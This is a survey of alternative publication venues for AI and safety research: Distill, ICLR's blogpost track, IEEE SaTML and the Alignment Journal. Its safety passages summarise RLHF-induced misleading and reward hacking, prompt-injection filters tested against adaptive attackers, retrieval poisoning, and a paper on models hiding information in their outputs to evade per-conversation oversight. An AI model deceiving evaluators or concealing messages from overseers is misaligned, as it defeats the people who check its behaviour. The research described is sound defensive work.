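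Distill was particularly important for interpretability. In 2020 Chris Olah, one of its editors, and several colleagues published *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* there. They argued that the units of an image-recognition network represent understandable features, and that the connections between them form small, readable circuits. They called these claims speculative and supported them with examples, such as neurons that detect curves. Much of the evidence was pictures, and a web page has room for far more of them than an eight-page paper. The article proposed a research programme more than it reported a finished result, so it would have been an awkward submission to a main track.

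In July 2021 the journal Distill announced a break of at least a year (Distill, 2021), and it has not resumed publication. Its volunteer editors were burnt out. They had often spent 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article and then had to decide whether to accept it. Few people had both the scientific and design skills the articles required, so the editors wrote many of them themselves, and critics accused them of using the journal for self-promotion.

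They had also stopped believing in the idea behind it. They had expected a journal's name to earn authors academic credit, but concluded that open-minded institutions valued a good article wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They also decided that the effort held authors back more than the lack of a venue did. These were impressions from four years' experience rather than survey results. They advised most authors to publish on their own websites, as Olah's later team at Anthropic has done with much of its interpretability work.

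### A simpler format with a conference behind it

Two months after Distill stopped, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues proposed in *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* that ICLR review and present blog posts. They argued that competitive, noisy reviewing encourages researchers to oversell their results, and that few people outside big companies and established research groups can keep a blog going. They thought Distill had stayed small partly because its elaborate diagrams intimidated authors and partly because no large conference backed it. They restricted posts to a plain text format and discouraged anyone from spending the 100 hours or more that Distill's guidelines mentioned.

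This dealt with the problem of effort. Whether ICLR's name would bring more credit than Distill's was a guess.

In the first edition, authors had to write about a paper that ICLR had already published. ICLR welcomed opinions on a paper's techniques or philosophy but did not want a verdict on its value. It has since dropped the restriction to ICLR papers, and ICLR's *2025* call invited five kinds of post:

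- reviews of past work, including its shortcomings
- new interpretations of existing concepts or techniques
- new perspectives on issues such as reproducibility
- analyses of the social implications of AI
- ideas that the authors tried and that did not work out

ICLR's 2026 call, for the track's fifth edition, kept all five. It also excluded "politically motivated" posts, as the track's website had the year before. ICLR has not defined the phrase. A post on how a licensing law would affect AI research is an analysis of social implications, but a reviewer who dislikes the law could call the post political. Researchers who write about AI governance might reasonably prefer a position paper track.

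### From pull request to poster

Authors write the post as a text file, remove their names and submit it to the track's GitHub repository as a pull request, which is a proposal to add files to someone else's project. According to ICLR, a program then checks that the pull request changes nothing else, builds the web page and gives it a public address. The authors enter that address on OpenReview, where reviewers submit their reviews. For 2026 the deadline was 7 December and the decision date was 21 February, 76 days later. Authors whose posts were accepted could present a poster at the conference in April.

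ICLR's 2025 *Reviewing Process* asks reviewers whether a post adds significant value to the papers it cites and supports what it adds with accurate, convincing and clear arguments. If the post isn't about a particular paper, reviewers consider whether it takes a novel perspective on a relevant topic. A post can meet these criteria without an experiment. ICLR also counts clarity and teaching value as part of a post's quality, whereas on the ICML and NeurIPS forms good presentation cannot make up for the lack of a contribution.

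The review is double-blind in a weaker sense than usual, because posts are submitted as pull requests from GitHub accounts and the edit history may reveal who wrote them. Reviewers are supposed to read only the finished page and not try to identify the author. ICLR considers this no worse than reviewing a paper that is already online as a preprint, and suggests that authors who want full anonymity open a new account. In 2022, authors had to keep their files private and upload them as a ZIP archive. ICLR dropped this requirement, giving up some anonymity, because many posts needed repairs once they went online.

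The rule on conflicts of interest has also loosened. In 2022, nobody could write about a paper by a recent collaborator or someone at their own institution, which also ruled out their own papers. ICLR (2023) replaced the ban with a duty to disclose the conflict, and reviewers now judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. Disclosure makes the post's author less anonymous, because a reviewer who learns that the author has a conflict with a four-person paper can narrow down who wrote the post.

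Authors may still not use a post to advertise their earlier publications. This rule is hard to apply to explanations. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* (2026) explains several approaches, including one that two of its authors, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, helped to develop. They are obviously well qualified to explain it, but a good explanation of a method also publicizes it. Distill's editors faced much the same complaint.

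### Submissions and acceptances

| Edition | Posts submitted | Posts accepted | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 60 | 20 | – |
| 2023 | – | 11 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | 31% |
| 2025 | 96 | 48 or 49 | 32% |
| 2026 | – | 58 | 27% |

ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* gives 48 accepted posts for 2025, while its *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 49 posters. Either way, ICLR accepted about half the submissions, compared with at most a third in 2022. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 58 posters but not the number of submissions, so it isn't clear whether the track has become easier to get into. The track is still tiny compared with the main track, which accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, or about 92 for every blog post.

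### Counting the 2026 posts

ICLR's *BlogTrack 2026* (2026), part of the programme for the April conference, lists all 58 posts with abstracts. The labels below are based on titles and abstracts. A post that unifies or reinterprets existing methods counts as explanation, even if it includes a derivation or a small experiment. The kind of post is unclear in eight cases, and the topic is unclear in five others.

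| Kind | Narrow safety | Other wide safety | Neither | Topic unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or conceptual analysis | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative result or replication | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Explanation or synthesis | 2 | 1 | 22 | 2 | 27 |
| Conventional | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Kind unclear | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 46 | 5 | 58 |

Explanations make up 47% of the list. The counts for TMLR and the position paper tracks included only one between them, so the blogpost track has made room for explanation. In a typical example, *UnigramLM: An Attempt at Writing The Missing Manual*, Clara Meister derives a common method of splitting text into pieces for a language model because she could not find a clean derivation anywhere. She also points out where the standard software departs from the mathematics.

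The track has done less for other neglected work. All four negative results concern other people's methods or claims. ICLR has invited submissions about failed ideas at least twice, but none of the 58 abstracts is mainly about its authors' own failed idea. Perhaps researchers send that work to workshops such as ICBINB, or don't write it up at all.

Seven posts are on safety.

| Post | Kind | Topic |
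|---|---|---|
| Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence | Explanation | Narrow safety |
| An Overview of Subliminal Learning | Explanation | Narrow safety |
| Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid? | Negative result | Narrow safety |
| Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment | Conventional | Narrow safety |
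| Generative AI Archaeology | Explanation | Other wide safety |
| Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs | Conventional | Other wide safety |
| The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox | Conventional | Other wide safety |

Narrow safety accounts for 7% of the posts, close to its 8% share of ICML's 2026 position papers. The share would be 16% if all five posts with an unclear topic were also about narrow safety. Two of the four narrow-safety posts are surveys, one of deceptive behaviour in current models and the other of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. In the loneliness post, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate an agent that earns reward for keeping a lonely person engaged. It learns to offer quick comfort that leaves the person just as lonely. None of the six arguments is about safety.

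### A map that may be a by-product

Andy Arditi's *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reinterprets a result that Park and colleagues published in 2025. They gave language models long sequences of words in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on a hidden map. The models learned to continue with a valid neighbour, and their internal representations of the words shifted until they resembled the map when plotted in two dimensions. A natural reading is that a model first rebuilds the map and then uses it to choose the next word.

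Arditi's explanation is simpler. Language models contain induction circuits, which follow the rule that if B came after A earlier in the text, B is a good guess the next time A appears. After the sequence "apple, bird, milk, bird, apple", the rule predicts "bird", which must be valid because consecutive words are always neighbours, so the model doesn't need a map. When Arditi disabled the components that make up these circuits, the model did substantially worse at the task than when he disabled random ones.

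Part of an induction circuit could produce the map. It mixes each word's representation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the map. For example, suppose four words in a row on the map, A–B–C–D, start with unrelated representations of equal length. Adding to each one the average of its neighbours' original representations makes A's similarity 0.87 to B, 0.29 to C and 0 to D, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction. After one round of mixing, similarity to A therefore falls with distance on the map. Arditi found that one such round applied to random representations was enough to recreate the map-like plot.

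The evidence about the task is stronger than the evidence about the map, because disabling a circuit tests what the model relies on, while the mixing experiment shows only that the map could arise as a by-product. A model might also build the map in some other way or use it for something else.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a runner-up for best post in 2025, made a similar correction. It examined geometric structures that recent papers had linked to concepts and found that such structures arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. Interpretability researchers draw many conclusions from patterns like these, so they need to know which ones arise from high dimensionality alone.

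### Bugs in a study of misleading answers

ICLR published *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* in 2025. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people, or another model standing in for them, rate highly. The paper argued that this can unintentionally teach a model to mislead people. This matters for safety because developers who rely on people to supervise a model would be training it to fool those people.

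Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the paper's code and experiments and reported major bugs. In their view, these made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, if a bug meant that the scoring model had no access to the text a question is about, it could not check the answers. A persuasive wrong answer would earn as much as a correct one, and the model being trained would learn to persuade. The results would then apply to a broken scorer but not to RLHF as developers normally use it.

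They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the paper's claims. A null result from one experiment doesn't show that RLHF never makes models misleading, and they conclude only that bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. Still, their result is more convincing than most null results because they identified specific faults that might have produced the earlier positive one.

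In 2022 ICLR let a paper's authors comment on a post about it during the post's review, so they could point out anything the blogger had missed. ICLR did not mention this in its 2025 or 2026 calls. If a post alleged bugs in a paper, the 2022 arrangement would protect the paper's authors from a careless accusation and give readers a reply to weigh against it.

### What a post is worth

ICLR said in 2022 that it would treat accepted posts as proceedings of the blog track, and it supplied a standard citation that lists them as conference papers. Authors can therefore list a post on a CV as a reviewed ICLR publication. ICLR has not specified whether posts are strictly archival, which matters to anyone who wants to expand one into a full paper.

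A web page is also easier to change than a printed paper. The abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* in ICLR's conference programme reports that text altered to fool a model falls in unusually stable regions of the network's early layers. The version on the track's website (ICLR, 2026) has a different subtitle, and its abstract places such text in unstable regions of a later layer, based on 1,000 examples of each of three attacks. Both findings could be true, since they concern different layers, but they suggest opposite accounts of how the attacks work. It is not obvious which version the reviewers approved, and anyone who cites the post should say which one they read.

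There is no evidence on how hiring committees treat ICLR blogposts. If Distill's editors were right, committees that value these posts would also have valued a good post on a personal website. Bubeck and colleagues could reply that Distill never had a large conference behind it, and that a poster at ICLR brings an audience even if it brings no formal credit.

At least one post has become a standard reference. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, appeared in the first edition and describes the coding choices needed to reproduce the published performance of this popular reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers regularly cite it when they implement the algorithm, although it contains no new method.

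## The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning

Most of the venues described so far accept papers on any area of machine learning, so a safety paper may go to reviewers who have never worked on safety. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which belongs to a large professional body for engineers, accepts only work on whether people can rely on machine learning systems, including when someone is trying to make them fail.

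The conference's first chairs were Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, both computer security researchers. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) announced that it would explore the vulnerabilities and robustness of machine learning systems and help to develop "a unified, coherent scientific community". The last aim probably explains why the chairs wanted a new conference. Researchers who studied attacks on machine learning could already publish at machine learning or security conferences, but this split them between two audiences. Unlike TMLR's founders, Papernot did not complain in the announcement that existing venues rejected good work.

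The first conference took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023, and later ones took place in Toronto, Copenhagen and, in March 2026, Munich. The conference remains closely linked to computer security. IEEE S&P's *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* lists Papernot as a programme chair for 2027. Security researchers have held that symposium since 1980.

For 2026, IEEE SaTML invited papers on the security, privacy and fairness of learning algorithms and systems. The topics listed in IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* also include interpretability and the verification of algorithms. The listed topic closest to alignment is "secure and safe machine learning in practice". The list does not include alignment itself, oversight or loss of control, though SaTML does not treat it as complete.

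### Three kinds of paper

The rules below come from the call for papers for IEEE SaTML 2025, *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. SaTML invited the same three kinds of paper for 2026.

| | Research | Systematization of knowledge (SoK) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Up to 12 pages | Up to 12 pages | 5 to 12 pages |
| Title starts with | No rule | "SoK:" | "Position:" |
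| What it must offer | New work, evidence or ideas | A clearer account of a major research area, or compelling evidence for or against long-held beliefs | A very well-argued treatment of a broader issue, such as an open challenge or an effect on society |

Reviewers judge all three on relevance, novelty, quality of execution and presentation. Novelty is an awkward criterion for a systematization, which mostly concerns other people's work, so reviewers presumably look for it in how the authors organise and assess that work.

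USENIX, which runs another large security conference, expects a systematization to be more structured and insightful than a survey, and allows new experiments that replicate and compare earlier solutions. Authors can therefore publish replications as part of a larger assessment, even if no single replication would surprise anyone.

*SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists three systematizations for 2023, four each for 2024 and 2025, and six for 2026. Some openly criticize their field. The 2025 list includes *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*, which is about methods for telling whether a model's training data contained a particular text.

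SaTML's position papers can be more explanatory than ICML's, because SaTML asks for visions, open challenges and technical perspectives and does not require a recommendation. In the first call, IEEE SaTML's *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the organisers welcomed positions "substantiated by facts or principled arguments", which suggests that reasoning alone could be enough. The 2025 description is shorter and does not require an experiment either. The paper by Hubinger and colleagues would therefore have fitted more easily at SaTML than at ICML, though they would still have had to persuade reviewers that the subject was relevant.

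### Review and revision

Authors submitted papers for the 2026 conference by 24 September 2025 and were due to receive decisions on 10 December, 77 days later. That is a shorter wait than at ICML or NeurIPS in 2026.

Each paper first gets two reviews. If the chairs see no path to acceptance, they reject it at that point, which in 2026 came five weeks after the deadline. This saves reviewers' time and lets authors move on, but two unsympathetic reviewers may be enough to get an unusual paper rejected.

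For the remaining papers, authors and reviewers have two weeks to exchange messages. Authors are supposed to concentrate on factual errors and specific questions, but they can discuss new results that help answer those questions. They can also change the paper itself, as at TMLR.

SaTML can then accept a paper, reject it or invite a major revision. Authors invited to revise get a detailed summary of what the reviewers expect and a limited time to do it, and the same reviewers judge the new version. NDSS, a security conference with a similar option, accepted 87.3% of the papers that went through major revision, compared with 16% of all valid submissions (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025, *NDSS'25 Statistics*). This gap overstates how much revision helps because the revised papers were already promising, though their authors also knew what they had to fix.

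SaTML also requires authors whose paper was rejected by another conference to attach the most recent reviews and explain how they responded. This should stop authors from resubmitting an unchanged paper in the hope of kinder reviewers. But it could hurt a conceptual paper if the new reviewers read an old complaint about missing experiments before forming their own view.

### A filter that stops 98% of attacks

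Security researchers usually state a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They also ask how well a defence would withstand an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes tactics to get around it. Neither idea is among SaTML's four written criteria, so the emphasis on them comes from the reviewers' training.

Suppose a group builds a filter that removes malicious instructions from web pages before an AI assistant reads them. The group tests it on 1,000 known malicious pages, and 2% get through, compared with 10% for the best earlier filter. A reviewer at a general conference would probably recommend accepting the paper because the method is new and shows a large improvement on a standard test.

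A security reviewer would want to know whether the attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting through at least once. The figure for the old filter is over 99%, so the new filter is better, but an attacker who kept trying would eventually get through either one.

Real attempts are not independent. Fifty similar pages might all fail for the same reason, but an adaptive attacker would learn from the failures, so the reviewer would want the group to test the filter against someone who knows how it works. Suppose they run this test and 60% of the new attacks get through. The authors might have left the test out at a general conference, because it makes the method look weak and nobody may have asked for it, but omitting it would be risky at SaTML. They could narrow their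 claim to attackers who reuse known methods, or use a major revision to improve the filter and test it again.

General conferences also have reviewers who know about security, but they cover far more subjects, so authors are less likely to get such a reviewer.

Researchers can sometimes prove a limit on what any attacker could achieve. IEEE SaTML's *Program* for 2026 includes a paper by Xiang, Wu and colleagues on language models that answer questions using retrieved passages, some of which an attacker may have planted. Their method divides the passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers. Suppose a simplified version takes a majority vote among ten groups, and eight give the same answer. One planted passage can change only one group's answer, so at least seven will still agree, whatever it contains. The published method combines answers in more complicated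 ways, and its guarantee covers only certain questions and a limited number of planted passages. Within those limits, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

Another paper in the programme, by Yao and Juarez, tests 14 existing methods of tracing an AI-generated image to the model that made it. The methods had looked accurate when nobody was trying to fool them. Yao and Juarez considered attackers who want to remove the identifying traces or blame another model, with either full or limited access. Removal often succeeded more than 80% of the time with full access and more than 50% with limited access.

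### Attackers and alignment

Alignment researchers can borrow these habits by treating the AI system itself as the possible attacker. They would specify what the system can do and what it knows about its overseers, then ask whether their safeguards would still work if it tried to evade them.

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi do something close to this in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, a position paper at the 2026 conference. They point out that a language model could hide information in its output and recover it when that output comes back as input, although developers usually assume that a model carries nothing over between sessions unless somebody stores it. For example, a model might choose slightly unusual words in a summary that a user later pastes into a new conversation. An overseer who checked each conversation separately could miss this.

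To show that this is possible, they built a hidden behaviour that a model activates only after a series of interactions meets certain conditions. They distinguish cases that people can create today, through prompting or extra training, from the more speculative possibility that models may develop the ability unintentionally. The demonstration would help the paper at a main track, but the argument about future models goes well beyond what it shows.

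*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) argues that the move to language models has made threat models harder to write because the harm is harder to define. Researchers who attack an image classifier can count its mistakes, but those who attack a language model have no formal definition of a "harmful" answer. They also often consider attackers with almost no limits, such as ones who can retrain the model. If this is right, a reviewer who insists on a precise threat model may favour safety problems that are easy to specify over ones that matter more. An argument about gradual loss of human influence, for example, might not involve an attacker.

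### Numbers and contents

SaTML published 40 papers in 2023, according to dblp's *SaTML 2023*. The 2026 programme numbers the posters for accepted submissions from 1 to 123, which implies that the conference has roughly tripled in three years. SaTML does not appear to have published submission totals or acceptance rates for any year, so it isn't clear whether it has become more or less selective. Details of a 2027 meeting do not appear to be public either.

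This section applies the counting rule to the 21 papers in the talk sessions on Monday 23 March 2026, using titles and abstracts from the conference programme. The kind is unclear for two papers and the topic is unclear for five, with one paper in both groups. Many security papers show that something fails, so a paper counts here as a negative result only if it is mainly about existing methods not working as intended. A paper that presents a new attack or defence counts as conventional.

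| Kind | Narrow safety | Other wide safety | Neither | Topic unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or conceptual analysis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative result or replication | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Explanation or synthesis | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Conventional | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Kind unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 21 |

At least 16 of the 21 papers (76%) are about safety by the wide definition, but only the paper on hidden memory (5%) clearly qualifies by the narrow one. Even if the 21 papers were a random sample, the true narrow share could be anywhere from under 1% to 24%, and they aren't random, because the organisers arranged the talks by subject. Three of the papers with an unclear topic are unlikely to add much to the narrow total, because they are about explaining a model's decisions or telling people how to change them.

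The complete list for 2023 gives a similar impression, although it contains only titles. None of the 40 is clearly about narrow safety. Two possible exceptions are a survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues of ways to interpret the inside of neural networks, and *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*. Either might be about alignment, or about explaining and regulating ordinary systems.

The large share of wide-safety papers is weak evidence that SaTML has made room for work that main tracks neglect, because those tracks have long accepted papers on attacks, privacy and fairness. Better evidence is that six of the 21 sampled papers (29%) are arguments, negative results or syntheses, compared with one of the 32 from TMLR. The sample, Monday's programme, probably overstates the share of syntheses, since it included two of the year's six. But SaTML clearly publishes some work that a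 reviewer looking for a new method would undervalue.

### Specialist reviewers and a smaller audience

FAccT, the ACM's fairness conference, is another specialist venue that accepts arguments. It began in 2018 and takes work from law, philosophy and social science as well as computer science. Its best-known papers include *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued, mainly from reasoning and earlier research, that ever-larger language models damage the environment and absorb harmful biases from their training data. FAccT would probably have better-qualified reviewers than SaTML for an argument about how companies or governments should use AI, while an argument about a technical weakness would fit SaTML better. FAccT concentrates on AI's effects on society, so most of its safety work falls outside the narrow definition.

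Critics worry that specialist conferences separate safety researchers from the people who build AI systems. Someone designing a new training method may stop at a safety poster at NeurIPS and ask a question, but is less likely to travel to a security conference. General conferences might also lose the reviewers who know how to test a defence. Supporters of specialist venues reply that these reviewers do more good where they can concentrate on the papers that need their expertise, as in the case of the filter. If developers rely on a badly tested defence, it may be worse than having none.

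The reply is persuasive for security, where reviewers have an established way to test claims. It is weaker for narrow safety, because SaTML publishes so little of it that an alignment paper may not get an alignment expert as a reviewer. ICML accepted at least 18 narrow-safety position papers in 2026, so an author who wants informed readers for a narrow-safety argument has reason to submit there instead.

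Specialists can also lose touch with practice. At the first SaTML, Apruzzese and colleagues presented *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, whose title refers to the mathematical attacks that researchers like to study. In 2026, Balagafsheh and colleagues presented interviews with 20 heads of information security at Canadian organisations. The interviewees' main worries about generative AI were leaks through everyday use of assistants, people steering assistants beyond the information they were supposed to retrieve, and fake voices used to make urgent fraudulent requests. SaTML deserves some credit for publishing these criticisms of its own field.

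A SaTML paper appears in formal IEEE proceedings, so its authors can list a conference publication on their CVs, but the paper is then ineligible for both NeurIPS and the joint track for journal papers. Organisers of the large conferences could reduce the separation between the venues by offering SaTML authors some of the poster places that journal authors leave unused.

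## The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is meant to give alignment papers the expert reviewers that SaTML may lack. It accepts papers all year, covers only the foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, and pays its reviewers.

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run the journal as managing editors. Riedel is a research scientist in the physics laboratory of NTT Research, and MacKinlay used to work at Data61, Australia's national information technology laboratory. They announced the project in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), saying they wanted work that deserves closer assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it doesn't raise a benchmark score.

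Eight senior editors decide what to publish: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Most are mathematicians or machine learning theorists, though Lazar is a philosopher and Saxe also works in neuroscience. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to run each review, and the whole board hears appeals. Seven advisers help with strategy but don't normally handle papers. They are Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Vincent Conitzer, Marcus Hutter, Geoffrey Irving, Victoria Krakovna and Jacob Tsimerman.

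The journal's host is Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that also runs a research fellowship and ILIAD, a group that supports mathematical alignment research. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also contributed money, and NTT Research has provided in-kind support. The managing editors expect the journal to become an independent non-profit later.

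### The first submissions

The editors first invited selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. Its home page that day listed four papers under review and none published.

The table labels the four papers by the counting rule, based on their titles and abstracts. The papers are submissions, so they show what authors have sent to the journal, not what it accepts.

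| Paper under review | Kind | Topic | Reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents | Conventional | Narrow safety | 0 of 2 |
| Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment | Unclear | Narrow safety | 0 of 2 |
| General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity | Conventional | Unclear | 1 of 2 |
| Superalignment Anti-Literature Review | Explanation or synthesis | Narrow safety | 2 of 3 |

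The two conventional papers prove theorems. The paper on fragile values identifies conditions under which an AI system could pass idealised alignment training and still cause a catastrophe, so it could count as either a theorem or a negative result. The last paper reviews 23 proposed ways of controlling a superintelligent system, concentrating on their limitations, and would have been the hardest to publish at a conference.

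### A claim that outlasts the model

Each paper in the journal should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The journal's examples are a theorem, an impossibility result, a formal framework, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, and a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Authors may include experiments to support or challenge such a claim.

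The paper on delegating authorization, for example, examines whether a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions when no reviewer fully shares the goals of that system's owner. Suppose the owner cares equally about safety and profit, while one reviewer cares only about safety and the other only about profit. Neither is reliable alone, since the first would approve an action that made the system slightly safer but bankrupted the owner. But if both must approve, and both answer honestly, no approved action can reduce either safety or profit, so the owner can't end up worse off.

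If the rule tolerates one objection, this guarantee fails, because the profit-minded reviewer could approve a dangerous action alone. A panel with two reviewers of each type restores the guarantee, since at least one of each type must still approve. The paper proves a general version of this condition and tests it with existing models, but the theorem's importance does not depend on those models.

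Google DeepMind's finding on sparse autoencoders would probably fail the test in its original form, because it concerned one tool's performance on particular models. To fit the journal, the team would need a more general result, such as a proof that features learned in a certain way must lose information that some detection tasks require. The experiments could then support the proof.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument about learned goals would meet the journal's criteria more easily, because it concerns what training can produce and does not depend on any existing system. The work on heuristic arguments by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, which did not easily fit any other venue's criteria, would too. Christiano advises the journal, so its suitability for this work is unsurprising.

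The journal especially welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but these fit poorly with the rest of its scope because most are about particular models. A finding that one chatbot concealed its mistakes would lose much of its significance if the chatbot were withdrawn. Authors could avoid this problem by using the chatbot to test a general prediction, but the editors will have to decide how general the prediction needs to be.

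### Negative results with a reason

The journal says it would like more negative results. It asks for impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that "failed for an articulable reason".

The last of these is unusual. Suppose a researcher defines an AI system's goal as the reward function that would make its behaviour optimal. The definition fails because a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so every system would have that goal. Researchers have known about this problem for decades, but finding a similar flaw in a newer definition could save others from repeating the attempt. Such a result is also easier to review than a failed experiment, because the reviewer can check the reasoning on paper without worrying about bugs or bad settings.

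In replies to questions about *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, the journal's organisers said they did not yet plan to support replications of empirical work, because they wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. They also gave low priority to accepting experiments before the results are known, because they considered foundational research less prone to publication bias than fields such as psychology. The later scope statement allows refutations, so the journal may accept a paper showing that a published result is wrong, but probably not one that confirms it.

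### Correctness, insight and value

The editors judge papers mainly on three criteria.

**Correctness** means readers should be able to believe the claims. Proofs must be right, arguments must be sound, and authors must state serious caveats prominently, such as in the abstract. Results that are hard to reproduce count for less. The criterion lists arguments alongside proofs and methods, so reviewers have less reason than at TMLR to wonder whether careful reasoning in ordinary language is acceptable evidence.

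**Insight** means that the paper must improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score doesn't usually do this. The work doesn't have to be strictly new, so a synthesis or a translation of ideas from another field can qualify.

**Value** is the most demanding criterion. A paper should be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers. The journal says that being useful to somebody at some time is not enough, and directs such papers to preprint servers or to venues that judge only correctness.

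TMLR requires only that some of its readers would be interested in a paper. Neither journal demands a large audience, so a paper that matters to ten specialists can get into either. But a reader can be interested in any number of papers, while only one at a time can be the most valuable for them to read. If there were 300 alignment researchers, at most 300 papers could meet the Alignment Journal's value criterion at any moment. A paper that all 300 found mildly interesting would fail it if each had something better to read.

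The next table gives the likely outcomes for several kinds of work, judging only from the written criteria.

| Work | TMLR | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that wins on two of six datasets, honestly described | Probably accepts | Rejects without review |
| The replication of B2T, the tool for finding visual biases | Accepted | Probably rejects without review |
| A proof that a proposed oversight method cannot work | Probably accepts | Probably accepts if the method matters to somebody now |
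| A careful argument about future systems, with no experiments | Uncertain | In scope, so value decides |
| A list of properties that a missing theory should have | Uncertain | In scope, so value decides |

The Alignment Journal therefore brings back the judgement of importance that TMLR removed, but leaves it to a small group of specialists instead of the whole field. This should help a paper on heuristic arguments, which most machine learning researchers would have no reason to read.

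The word "now" could hurt slow work. A definition that will be useful only once somebody proves a theorem about it in five years may not be anyone's best reading today, though on a generous interpretation it could be for whoever is trying to prove the theorem. The journal's policy on extended papers is better for slow programmes. It follows JMLR's in letting a group that has published early pieces at conferences submit a substantially deeper version, which TMLR forbids.

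### How review works

Authors can submit a paper in any format, but they must first post it under their own names on a standard preprint server, unless the server doesn't take that kind of paper. Reviewers will therefore know who wrote it. The organisers considered author anonymity hopeless because papers now circulate early and language models can guess who wrote them.

Many details of the process come from *An Alignment Journal* (2026), a set of tentative plans that the organisers published before launch. If the editors don't reject a paper at once, they announce it publicly, and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Editors check volunteers' expertise as they would any other reviewer's, and they normally invite no more than one reviewer suggested by the author. Self-nomination should find reviewers who want to read the paper. However, the public announcements let outsiders work out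 which papers the journal reviewed but didn't publish, which may put off authors who fear a public rejection.

Reviewers stay anonymous during a confidential discussion with the authors. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. The organisers admit that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out.

One reviewer then writes a short public guide to the accepted paper, covering its contributions, its weaknesses and who should read it. The journal originally called this guide a reviewer abstract and now calls it a review summary. The authors don't have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors cannot settle on acceptable wording.

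ILIAD tried this at its 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. One paper there, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, was about when large random neural networks behave like random functions. This matters to the Alignment Research Center's work on explaining networks, because researchers need to know what a network does by chance before they look for the reasons behind anything else it does. Dunbar and Aaronson state in their abstract that such a network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent if the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

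ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output averages about 0.40. As a result, two unrelated inputs leave a wide random layer with a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32. Subtracting 0.40 from the function brings the correlation back to zero. In their version, the anonymous reviewer explained the conjecture that the authors built on this result, and added that the result was a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known ones. A reader deciding whether to study the proofs would want to know that, and authors rarely say it about their own work.

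### Paying reviewers

The journal pays reviewers and gives them a bonus for being early. In *An Alignment Journal*, the organisers proposed the following rates as a starting point:

- $100 plus $20 a page, not counting appendices
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

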